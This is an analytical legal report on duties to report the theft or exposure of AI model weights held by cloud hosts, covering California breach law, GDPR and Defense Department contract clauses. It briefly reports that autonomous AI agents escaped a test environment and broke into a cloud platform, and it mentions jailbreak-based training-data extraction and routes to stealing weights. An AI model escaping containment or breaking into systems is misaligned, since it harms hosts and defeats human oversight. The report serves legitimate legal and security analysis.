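# Duties to Report the Exposure of Hosted AI Model Weights

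## What does it mean for hosted weights to be exposed, and who could owe a report?

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model responds to an input. The companies that develop large models often place copies of the weights on a cloud company's computers, where government agencies and private firms use the model over a network. If an outsider copies the weights from those computers, or could have copied them, several laws and contracts might oblige someone to report it. Legislators and contract drafters wrote most of these rules for other losses, such as stolen personal records, leaked government information or service outages. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026), an analysis for Reuters Legal News, found no single federal framework in the United States for AI security incidents. Whether anyone must report exposed weights therefore depends on what each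 rule covers and which company it binds.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined weights as all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. The largest models' weights fill terabytes of storage. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since superseded, and a thief who has the finished file avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief still needs computing power, which RAND then priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the parameters fit into, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer this from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics processors, describes how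 a competitor could reuse stolen weights, train them further or sell access to them at negligible marginal cost.

A developer can't revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer can't watch for abuse or close an account. Many of a model's safeguards are also stored in the weights, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, anyone who obtains the weights could remove those safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version. By 2024, RAND had counted one certain and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

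A report can give other people time to act, even though it cannot get the file back. An agency can prepare for attackers who use the model without restrictions, and the host's other clients can check their own files.

Even when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, someone who alters a hosted copy can harm the people who use it. RAND left such models out of its study on the ground that guarding particular copies of a public file has no value.

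*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can gather onto a few guarded servers, with algorithmic know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. In principle, a host can identify which weight file an intruder took and when. The paper also notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to develop them, so the loss may extend beyond a single model.

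Reporting rules may treat stock weights and fine-tuned weights differently. Stock weights are the ones a developer supplies to every customer. Fine-tuned weights have been trained further on one customer's data and arguably contain some of it.

### Developer, host and customer

Throughout this report, the developer is the party that owns the weights, the host is the cloud company that stores and runs them, and the customer is the agency or firm that uses the model.

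Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many developers, is a clear example of how the host, the developer and the customer divide control of a model and access to its records. AWS owns and manages the machines. It keeps each developer's models in a dedicated deployment account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Developers also cannot see customers' prompts or Bedrock's service logs, as AWS's *Security* explains. A customer can log its own calls to the model, but AWS leaves this log off by default, and neither AWS nor the developer can read it. For some models, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* rules out sharing them with outside developers.

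If someone copied a model's weight file out of storage, the traces would be in the host's storage and network records, not in a log of calls to the model. So on Bedrock, the developer and the customer both depend on the host to learn of the copying, even though the developer owns the file.

Some arrangements are less tidy. A developer may rent bare machines and run the model itself, in which case it holds more of the logs. A customer may bring its own weights to the host, making it both customer and owner. The host may itself use another company's machines. These arrangements complicated two intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. On 23 October criminals attacked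 an outside cloud provider that housed Fireworks's research machines, and the next day they reached those machines through the provider. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that Fireworks confirmed the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, says that the intruders reached unfinished weights belonging to a few customers and that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or outputs leaked.

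One of those customers, the software company Notion, published a dated account of what it heard, *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Notion lost chat transcripts, not weights, but the order of events would be much the same for either. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on 24 October. Notion first heard from Fireworks nine days later, on the evening of 2 November, and understood that the intruders had taken only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data. It confirmed the final set of affected data on 8 November, and Notion wrote to its own customers the next day. Each company learned later than the one before it, and Notion had to rely on data from Fireworks to work out what it had lost.

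An intrusion on a host's computers can also begin with a flaw in code that a customer runs on them. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had exploited a security gap in code a customer was running on the platform, and that Modal's own systems had no flaw. If a rule required a report from the company whose system an intruder compromised, Modal and its customer could each argue that the duty fell on the other.

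### Copying, access, reachability and tampering

Exposure, in its general sense, covers any event in which an unauthorised party copied, read or altered the weights, or could have reached them. A rule that covers one of these events may well leave out another.

The clearest case of exposure is a confirmed copy, where the host has evidence, such as a record of a large transfer, that the weights went to someone with no right to them.

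With unauthorised access, the host knows that someone got into the account or machine that holds the file, but not what they did there. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, was in roughly this position in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data and had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

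A misconfiguration can leave the weights within reach of outsiders even if nobody is known to have taken them. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. They range from stolen credentials and bribed staff to armed break-ins. Several concern hosting directly: incorrect configuration, additional and less secure copies of sensitive data, and vendors with access to information. A misconfiguration gives a thief an opportunity but may never lead to a theft, so whether it must be reported depends on whether the rule covers potential as well as actual harm.

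Tampering means altering the weights, which can happen without anyone copying them out of the host's systems. Gold argues that a compromised model leaves no clean log entry, and that investigators may struggle to tell the statistical shifts in its outputs from ordinary drift. This seems right for a model corrupted during training, but it is less convincing for a finished file in a host's storage. *CloakLM* describes the weights in use as files that stay the same across millions of requests, so a host that recorded a digital fingerprint of such a file at the start can check whether the stored copy still matches.

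RAND also counts model extraction as a route to theft. The attacker sends a model thousands of queries and builds an imitation from the answers. Gold points out that each query may look legitimate and that extraction involves no unauthorised access in the traditional sense. Because the attacker never reaches the weights, extraction is not exposure as defined above, and a host could follow every rule about intrusions without noticing it.

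### The parts of a reporting duty

Any duty to report has five parts. It binds the host, the developer, the customer, or more than one of them. It has a trigger, meaning the facts that make it apply. It usually has a threshold of seriousness, so that a trivial event does not count even if it fits the trigger. It also has a recipient, which may be a regulator, a contracting agency, another company or the public, and a deadline for reporting.

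Triggers come in four kinds.

| What sets off the duty | Example |
|---|---|
| The information affected | A breach law applies when an outsider acquires people's Social Security numbers. |
| The system affected | A contract clause applies when an intruder gets into a system that holds controlled government information. |
| The harm done | A statute applies when an attack injures someone or interrupts an essential service. |
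| A contract promise | A host has agreed to tell the developer about any unauthorised access to its files. |

A single rule can combine these triggers, for instance by requiring both a listed kind of system and a certain degree of harm. The kind of trigger matters a great deal for weights because breach laws are mostly triggered by the exposure of listed types of personal information, and Gold observes that an intruder who takes weights has not obtained anyone's Social Security number. A trigger based on the kind of system may apply whatever the intruder took. Contract promises can cover anything the parties choose, though Gold warns that companies often drafted their vendor agreements with conventional breaches in mind. A company that misjudges its duty risks public alarm and lawsuits if it reports too much, or a penalty if it reports too little and the incident surfaces later.

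Rules differ on when the reporting deadline starts to run. It may run from when a company discovers an incident, identifies it as reportable, reasonably believes that one occurred, or finds that it is material, meaning important enough to matter to the people the rule protects. A first report normally meets the deadline, but the company may then have to correct it. Early reports about weights can be wrong. According to 杨, the bulletin that Fireworks issued on 9 October, three days after it discovered the first intrusion, mentioned no sign that account or model data had leaked. The company disclosed the loss of unfinished weights a month later.

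### The Monday case

A hypothetical case helps compare the rules. On Monday at 09:00, a host sees that an unknown party has copied a weight file from its government cloud region, a group of data centres reserved for public-sector work. The intruder did not access any prompts or outputs. The host confirms the copy on Tuesday at 15:00 and tells the developer on Thursday at 09:00. There is no sign of injury or service interruption.

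Thirty hours pass between the first sign and the confirmation, and another 42 before the developer hears. Suppose a rule required a report within 72 hours. If the period started when the host first saw the copying, it would end on Thursday at 09:00, just as the developer learns of the theft. If it started at the confirmation, it would end on Friday at 15:00. If the developer had its own period, starting when it learned of the theft, it would have until Sunday at 09:00.

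The case has three variants, which differ in whose model it is and what lies near it:

- In Variant A the file holds stock weights, and the customer is a civilian agency.
- In Variant B the file again holds stock weights, but the customer is part of the Defense Department and keeps controlled unclassified information (CUI) on the same system. CUI is unclassified information that a US law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard or restrict.
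- In Variant C the file holds weights that someone fine-tuned on an agency's controlled data.

Variant A comes closest to testing the weights alone. Variant B keeps the same stolen file but changes the system around it, which matters for any reporting trigger that depends on the system. In Variant C, the file itself may count as controlled information if the law treats numbers derived from controlled data the same way as the data.

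## Can weights themselves count as personal data or controlled government information?

Some reporting duties cover only certain kinds of information, usually personal data or controlled government information. The theft of a weight file triggers such a duty only if the file counts as one of those kinds. Weights may qualify even though nobody can open the file and read a patient's name or the design of a radar. Developers compute weights from text and images that may include such information, and researchers have recovered some training material from finished models.

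### The list in California's breach law

California was early to require notice of data breaches, and every other state eventually followed, according to Recording Law's legal reference page *California Data Breach Notification Laws*. Civil Code section 1798.82, reproduced on FindLaw, covers private businesses. A business that owns or licenses the data must notify a California resident when an unauthorised person acquires the resident's unencrypted personal information, or when the business reasonably believes that someone has.

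Personal information here means a surname with a first name or initial, joined to at least one item from a list:

- a Social Security number, or another unique number from a government document such as a passport
- a bank account or card number, with whatever code opens the account
- medical or health insurance information
- biometric data that serves to authenticate someone, such as a fingerprint
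- genetic data
- data from automated number-plate readers

A username or email address also counts, even without a name, if the thief obtains the password or security answer that goes with it.

Since 1 January 2026, a business has had 30 calendar days after discovering a breach to send the notices. According to Constangy, a US law firm, it must also notify the state's Attorney General when more than 500 residents must be notified. A company that only holds the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately after discovering the breach. If a stolen weight file did contain listed information, the host would therefore have to notify the developer long before the developer's own 30-day deadline.

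Weights normally fall outside this California law. Gold argues that someone who steals weights obtains nobody's Social Security number, and this is true of most weight files. The law's list of protected data also omits many other personal details, so a model may have memorised a private person's street address, phone number and employer without containing anything on that list.

The wording leaves some room for the opposite argument. Medical information includes any information about an individual's medical history or condition, and the exemption for public information covers only government records. A chatbot can state that a named actor had cancer, so on a literal reading its weights combine a name with medical information. That reading would make almost every large language model a store of protected data, which the legislature can hardly have intended. A breach must also compromise the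 security, confidentiality or integrity of the information, which is hard to show for something newspapers have already printed. The argument is much stronger for a model trained on a hospital's private notes.

The definition of genetic data comes closest to covering weights expressly, because it includes data in any format and anything inferred from the analysis of a biological sample. A model trained on named patients' genomes might qualify if the file still connects a result to a name. A developer could not avoid the statute by calling training a form of encryption, because the statute defines encrypted data as data that a generally accepted security technology has made unreadable.

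California's *AB 1008* (2023), enacted in 2024, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to recognise that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. That act gives residents rights over the data that businesses collect about them. Breach notification falls under a separate statute, section 1798.82, which has its own definition of personal information, so the amendment did not add weights to the types of data covered by that section.

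Tampering alone does not trigger the California duty, because a breach requires someone to acquire data. Gold gives the example of a credit-scoring model that an attacker has poisoned so that it misjudges one demographic group. The people it misjudges suffer harm, although nobody has acquired a record about them.

### What researchers have extracted from models

The case for treating weights as personal data depends on memorisation, models' tendency to reproduce parts of their training data word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, which the researchers compared with a large collection of web data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries. Memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email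 addresses, appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they tested for such details.

More recent studies have used books, because anyone can check the output against the published text. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested 50 books on 17 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. They gave each model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact words that follow in the book. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could generate nearly the whole text from its opening words.

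In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test on four commercial models, without access to the weights. They recovered 95.8% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. A thief who holds the weights can remove such safeguards and avoid any external filters the developer used, so tests through a public interface probably understate what the thief could recover.

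The novel does not show that a model retains every fact in its training data. A famous book appears on the web many times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, whereas a private person's details may appear only once. Fine-tuning reduces this difference because a customer may train a model on a few thousand records and pass through them several times. A record that exists nowhere else can then still leave a recoverable trace.

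### The European test of anonymity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no list like California's, so a memorised phone number is enough. It does not apply to anonymous information, so the argument in Europe is about whether a trained model is anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) ensures that national regulators apply the GDPR consistently. At the Irish regulator's request, it issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which concluded that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each model separately. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it.

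Under the Board's test, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person whose data was used in training. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

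According to the European Data Protection Board, some models can never count as anonymous, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it, or a model designed to answer questions about specific people with data from its training.

Much of the opinion applies to theft, although the Board was writing about anonymity in general. The Board told regulators to consider both access by unintended third parties and unintended disclosure of the model itself. It also noted that limiting a model's outputs may do nothing to stop extraction by a person with direct access. If a developer's model passes tests against known attacks, that shows only that it resists those attacks.

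The Board also accepted that a regulator might reach a different conclusion about a model open only to employees than about one open to the public. A developer could therefore regard closed weights as anonymous partly because few people can attack them. That reason no longer applies once an outsider has the file. The Board's instruction to consider unintended disclosure implies that the developer should have allowed for theft from the beginning. If it did not, its claim of anonymity will be weakest when it has to decide whether to report.

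Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024, five months before the Board's opinion. It argued that storing a large language model is not processing personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records numerical relationships between them, and in the authority's view those numbers do not identify anyone. On this view, a person's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the surrounding system but not to the model itself. The authority knew of extraction attacks but did not think they settled the matter, since they may require disproportionate effort.

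The two positions differ mainly over whose efforts to count. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises case law from the EU's Court of Justice, under which a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Those limits may constrain an ordinary chatbot user, but they do little to constrain someone who has already broken the law to get the weights and can now run as many queries as the available hardware permits. The Board's approach therefore seems better for stolen weights. It also carries more authority, because national regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of it.

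### What follows under GDPR Articles 33 and 34

If the weights contain personal data, their theft is a personal data breach. The GDPR defines such a breach as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This definition is broader than California's because it covers an intruder altering the weights, or accessing the file even if there is no proof that it was copied. A misconfiguration that nobody exploited would probably not count as a breach.

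The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and on any processor that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller of a breach without undue delay, however minor it seems. The controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people too when the risk to them is high.

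The developer would normally be the controller for stock weights, and the host would be its processor. If a customer has had a model fine-tuned on its own records, the customer may well be the controller of whatever the model memorised from them.

Suppose the developer in the Monday case serves European users and the GDPR applies to the stolen file. Under the Board's guidance on breaches, a controller becomes aware of a breach when its processor informs it. The developer would then have until Sunday at 09:00 to report the breach, six days after the host first saw the copying. The host would have to justify the 42 hours it waited after confirming the copy, because "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline.

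A developer that accepts all of this may still have nothing to report. If it trained general-purpose weights on public web pages, it can argue that the thief learns little that a search engine would not reveal, so the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must still keep a record of the breach and its reasoning. That reasoning does not apply to weights fine-tuned on patients' letters, because the letters were never public and one recovered passage could harm the person it describes.

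The European Commission proposed amending these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the EU had not changed them by early December 2026. The proposal would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report to the regulator only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). According to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would also allow the same data to be personal for one organisation and not for another.

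If that change to the definition had been adopted, a host with no realistic means of extracting anyone's details from a weight file could have argued that the file was not personal data for that host, and that it therefore owed the developer no notice under Article 33. Under the higher threshold, most thefts of stock weights would not have to be reported to the regulator, but the theft of a model trained on medical records still would.

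Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the longer deadline and the higher threshold in February 2026. They opposed the new definition, as did the member states. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that negotiations can begin only when the Parliament has agreed its own position.

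The Council's working draft from May 2026 also bears on the dispute between Hamburg and the Board. Its explanatory recitals refer to personal data that an AI model may have "retained" or "memorised". Under these recitals, developers would protect such data from disclosure where erasing it would mean re-engineering the model. Draft recitals are not binding, but the wording of these implies that a model can contain personal data.

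### What makes government information controlled

American rules on controlled information depend more on where the information came from than on who might be harmed. The general definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI), in Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers unclassified information that the government created or possesses, or that another entity created or possesses on the government's behalf. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit an agency to safeguard the information or limit its distribution. The definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or the company created or holds it for one.

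*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a subpart of the Defense Department's procurement rules, defines two narrower terms. Controlled technical information is technical information with a military or space application that is subject to controls on its access, use or release. It must also be information that would qualify, if circulated, for one of the department's distribution statements B to F, the labels that restrict a technical document to certain recipients. The term excludes information that is lawfully public without restrictions. Because this exclusion requires lawful publication, a thief who posts stolen weights online does not release them from control.

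Covered defense information, the broader of the two terms, is the one used in defence contracts. It includes controlled technical information and every other category in the government's CUI Registry that requires protection. The information must also be linked to a defence contract. Either the department supplied it and marked it or identified it in the contract, or the contractor collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored it in support of the contract.

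The link to the contract is easy to show for hosted weights, even stock ones, because a host that runs a model for the Defense Department stores and uses the weights to perform its contract. Whether the weights are covered therefore depends on the other half of the definition, which requires that some law, regulation or policy control the information.

### Are weights software or data?

The Defense Department defines technical information as technical data or computer software. The subpart takes both terms from contract clause 252.227-7013, on intellectual property, and weights don't fit neatly into either. The clause defines a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can cause a computer to perform an operation. A separate program reads the weights and multiplies them with the input, so the weights are not instructions by themselves.

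On the other hand, the clause's definition of software covers algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the software. The EDPB described any AI model as an algorithm whose functioning depends partly on its weights. On that view, a weight file is the larger part of the software, since the program that runs it may be short and publicly available.

Weights would very probably be technical information whether a court called them software or a database. The clause excludes computer databases from software, and a lawyer could call a weight file a database. But technical data covers recorded information of a scientific or technical nature in any form, and the subpart lists data sets, executable code and source code as examples of technical information. The label matters more for the licence rights the government receives than for reporting.

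### Stock, fine-tuned and purpose-built weights

The table applies the defence definitions to the weight files of three models. A developer built the first, a general-purpose model, with private money. Someone fine-tuned the second on controlled data for the department, and a contractor trained the third for a military task, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage.

| Element | Stock weights | Fine-tuned on controlled data | Built for a military task |
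|---|---|---|---|
| Technical data or software | Very probably | Very probably | Very probably |
| Military or space application | Arguable | Depends on the data and the task | Yes |
| Controls on access or release | Only the developer's own, as a rule | Arguable, and clearer if the data is recoverable | Normally yes |
| Not lawfully public | Yes, unless the developer published them | Yes | Yes |
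| Link to a defence contract | Yes, if the host uses them to perform it | Yes | Yes, if done under the contract |

For stock weights, the requirement of controls is a stronger obstacle than the requirement of a military application, because a developer keeps its weights secret for commercial reasons and that secrecy is not a government control. It could be argued that a model meets the military application requirement as soon as a military customer uses it, but a spreadsheet program would then meet it too, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing.

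An agency's copy of a model's weights could well be CUI if the developer gave the weights to the agency in confidence. The CUI Registry has a category for proprietary business information, and the department's reasons for restricting a document under a distribution statement include protecting a company's proprietary information. But on a service like Bedrock, the host keeps the file and the agency never receives a copy.

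The defence subpart gives some support to treating a company's secrets separately. It has a separate term, contractor attributional/proprietary information, that includes trade secrets and commercially sensitive information that a company does not usually share. The government must protect such information when a contractor includes it in an incident report. Stock weights fit that description well, and the separate term would be odd if every contractor's trade secret were already covered defense information.

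The rule's history slightly supports the opposite reading. An industry commenter asked the Department of Defense to exclude a contractor's own information that the contractor does not deliver to the government. The department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), which made the present definition final, rewrote the definition without adding that exclusion. A contractor therefore can't keep weights outside the rule merely by showing that it owns them and never delivered them.

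In the same document, the department explained that export-controlled information, a category of CUI, becomes covered defense information only through a link to defence work. The clause does not require protection for the same information when it is held for an unrelated purpose.

Fine-tuned weights are the hardest case. The simplest argument for treating them as controlled is that they contain the controlled data. If a model can be prompted to reproduce a paragraph of a restricted manual, then whoever copied the weights has copied that paragraph, in an unusual format. The EDPB reasons similarly about personal data, and the American definitions don't limit information to forms that people can read.

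A broader argument is that weights can be controlled even if no one can recover the training data from them, because the contractor developed them for the department from controlled material and their usefulness comes from that material. A model trained on failure reports for a missile may reveal which parts fail, even if it never reproduces a sentence from a report. The objection is that control applies to information that a law or policy identifies, and no such law mentions numbers computed from controlled data. An average of a thousand restricted records may disclose nothing about any of them, and it would be strange to restrict it forever because of its source. The sensible test is probably what a holder of the weights could learn from them. That test would cover the missile model, but not a model that has learned only an agency's house style.

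How the contractor stored the fine-tuning also matters. It may have changed the whole model or saved its changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, that the host loads on top of the stock weights. If it used an adapter, an intruder who took only the stock file would have none of what the model learned from the agency.

Weights built for a military task under a defence contract are the easiest to categorize. They can be controlled technical information even if every training image was public, because the test is whether the weights themselves have a military application and are subject to controls. A company that built the same model for its own purposes, without a defence contract, would have no covered defense information, though it might still be subject to export controls.

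### What marking changes

In 2016, several companies told the Department of Defense that contractors should not have to decide what information is covered, and that the rule should apply only to information the department had marked. The department accepted a duty to mark or identify the information it supplies, but it expected contractors to recognise covered information that they develop themselves during the work.

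If the department supplies controlled data for fine-tuning, it must mark or identify the data. It has no such duty for the resulting weights, because the contractor produces them. An unmarked weight file can still be covered defense information, so a contractor who waits for a label may miss the reporting deadline.

A contracting officer who labeled a stock model "CUI" would not thereby make its weights CUI, because the definition requires a basis in law or policy. Ignoring the label would still be a considerable risk, and few contractors would take it. It is better for the parties to name the fine-tuned weights in the contract or task order and state whether they are controlled. They can do this before any intrusion, while they still have time to test what the model reproduces.

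### Variants A and C

In Variant A, where the thief takes stock weights that serve a civilian agency, California's law requires no notice unless the file links names to listed information in a form that a thief could use. If the GDPR applies to the developer, it has no personal data breach to report under Hamburg's reading, but under the Board's reading it has until Sunday morning to decide whether the theft puts anyone at risk. If the training data was public, the developer may reasonably decide that the theft does not.

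The weights in Variant A are probably not CUI either, because the developer created them for its own business and the agency never possessed them. A government lawyer could argue that a host holds a file on the government's behalf if it keeps the file in a region reserved for public-sector work. But where the file is stored doesn't seem to determine whom the host keeps it for. The question would matter more under the proposed CUI clause for civilian contracts, which would attach a reporting duty to CUI status.

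In Variant C, the thief takes weights that someone fine-tuned on an agency's controlled data. If training on controlled data is enough to make weights controlled, the copying that the host confirmed on Tuesday at 15:00 is a loss of controlled information. If control depends on what a thief could learn from the weights, somebody has to test the model first. Such tests can take longer than the 72 hours that defence contractors have to report, and a test that finds nothing rules out only the attacks that the testers tried.

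Variant C can also involve personal data. If the agency's records joined names to medical details or Social Security numbers, and the model can reproduce them, a business holding the weights would have a plausible duty under California's law to tell the owner of the data immediately. The host may not know that the weights contain such data. It can see that someone copied them, but only the agency and whoever did the fine-tuning know which records were used.

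## What must be reported when the customer is the Defense Department?

A company that sells to the Defense Department takes on most of its reporting duties by signing the contract. These duties are in two standard clauses of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's procurement rules. The safeguarding clause (252.204-7012) applies to contractors that handle covered defense information. The cloud clause (252.239-7010) applies to cloud services that a contractor provides to the department. Weights are often not covered defense information themselves, but under either clause a contractor may have to report the theft of weights that contain no controlled information, because the duty depends mainly on which system the intruder reached.

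### The trigger in the safeguarding clause

Paragraph (c)(1) of the safeguarding clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, requires a report when a contractor discovers a cyber incident that affects any of the following:

- a covered contractor information system, which is an unclassified system that handles covered defense information and that a contractor owns, runs or has someone run for it
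- the covered defense information on such a system
- the contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support, which is transport or logistics that the government has designated as critical to moving or sustaining its forces

Operationally critical support would matter for weights only if the contract identified the model's work as part of that support, which it might do for a model that schedules airlift.

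A cyber incident is any action taken through computer networks that results in a compromise, or that harms or could harm a system or the information on it. A compromise happens when information reaches unauthorised people, or when someone breaks a system's security policy and may have disclosed, altered, destroyed or copied something without permission.

Neither definition is limited to controlled information. Suppose a host runs a commercial model for the department, and department staff put controlled documents into their prompts. A thief then copies only the model's weights. The copying is a compromise and therefore a cyber incident, and it affects a system that handles covered defense information. The host must report it even though the thief took nothing that belongs to the department.

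The rest of paragraph (c)(1) supports this reading. Once the trigger is met, the contractor must review its systems for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information, and must report the incident regardless of what the review finds.

The department knew that its definition of a cyber incident was broad. Before it issued *Network Penetration Reporting and Contracting for Cloud Services* (2016), the final rule that settled most of the present wording, several companies objected to reporting potential harm to a system when nobody had compromised covered defense information. They asked the department to delete the words "or potentially" from the definition, but the department kept them.

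### How a host might argue that it owes no report

A host's best argument is that a theft of model weights affects no covered system. The safeguarding clause defines an information system as a "discrete set of information resources", and Amazon Bedrock keeps the developers' models in dedicated accounts, apart from customers' own records. A host could argue that such an account is a separate system that holds no covered defense information.

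This argument is stronger for a master copy in storage than for a copy in use, because the machines that run the model also process the prompts, and if the prompts are controlled, those machines are part of a covered system. The argument also weakens if one set of administrator credentials opens both the weight store and the customer's records, because an intruder who holds those credentials is a potential threat to both. A host that plans to rely on the boundary should define it in its security plan before an incident.

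The safeguarding clause's definitions also limit what must be reported. If the department uses a model only on public documents, the system may hold no covered defense information, in which case the clause requires no report. The clause also covers only actions taken through computer networks, so it may not cover an employee who walks out with a file on a storage drive, though it does cover one who uploads the same file to a stranger.

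Tampering is easier to classify than a misconfiguration that leaves weights open to the internet, because unauthorised modification is one form of compromise. The definition of compromise also includes unintentional disclosure that "may have occurred", so a host that misconfigured its system and has no access logs can't easily rule out disclosure and should probably report. A host whose logs show that no outsider connected can reasonably argue that there was no incident.

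The most serious limit of the safeguarding clause is that it may not cover every copy of a model the department uses. A host may keep the same stock weights in both its commercial and its government regions. If a thief takes the commercial copy, and that region handles no covered defense information, the clause requires no report. The thief can still study the model for weaknesses just as well as if the file had come from the government region. Because the clause is built around systems, it protects the department's data reasonably well but gives only patchy warning when the models it uses are exposed.

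### From discovery to damage assessment

The contractor must report the incident through an online portal called DIBNet within 72 hours of discovering it. Filing requires a digital credential called a medium assurance certificate, and a host that waits until an intrusion to apply for one will lose some of the 72 hours.

The safeguarding clause does not define discovery, and a host might prefer to start the 72-hour period when it confirms a theft. In 2016 one company told the Department of Defense that 72 hours was too short to investigate an incident, confirm it and gather the required details. The department answered that a contractor should report whatever it has within 72 hours and send a follow-on report if it learns more. That answer makes little sense if the period starts only at confirmation. The definition of a cyber incident also suggests an earlier start, because it includes potential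 effects.

The clause then sets out what the contractor has to do:

1. It reviews its network to identify the compromised computers, servers, data and user accounts. The review extends to other systems on the network that the intruder may have reached.
2. It files the report with the elements that the portal requires.
3. If it finds and isolates malicious software, it sends a sample to the department's Cyber Crime Center, and never to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract.
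4. It preserves images, meaning complete copies, of every system it knows to be affected, along with the relevant network records. It keeps them for at least 90 days after filing, while the department decides whether it wants them.
5. If the department asks, it provides further information or equipment for forensic analysis.
6. If the department decides to assess the damage, the contractor hands over the material it has preserved.

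An image of the machine that an intruder entered may include the weight file, so the duty to preserve images may require the host to keep another copy of the stolen file. The department may ask for that copy. The contractor is supposed to mark any trade secrets in what it hands over, as far as practicable. If the file belongs to a developer with no part in the contract, the host does the marking, and the developer may never learn that the government has a copy.

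Under the department's procurement policy, a contracting officer must not treat a reported incident, by itself, as evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security. The officer must also consult the department's cyber security staff before assessing compliance. These rules address a concern that may make some contractors hesitate to report, which is that a report looks like an admission of poor security.

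### Cloud services for the department

The cloud clause, DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), applies when a contractor uses cloud computing to provide information technology services under its contract. Paragraph (d) requires the contractor to report all cyber incidents related to that service, again through DIBNet, however minor the incident and even if the service holds no covered defense information. For example, the host must report an intruder copying stock weights from a service that department staff use only to summarise public web pages.

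The exclusion in the clause's definition of government-related data has no effect on reporting, because paragraph (d) does not use that term. The definition covers material that a contractor creates or obtains by storing or processing government data, but it leaves out software code and algorithms "not uniquely applied to the Government data". This exclusion probably covers stock weights but not weights fine-tuned for the department. It matters for other duties, such as the restriction on using government-related data for anything except managing the service.

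The cloud clause sets no reporting deadline in hours or days. Its only fixed period is the 90 days for preserving images, which starts when the contractor submits the report. A deadline could still come from the host's service agreement or from the department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. Paragraph (b)(2) requires the contractor to maintain the safeguards in that guide, normally in the version in effect when the department invited offers.

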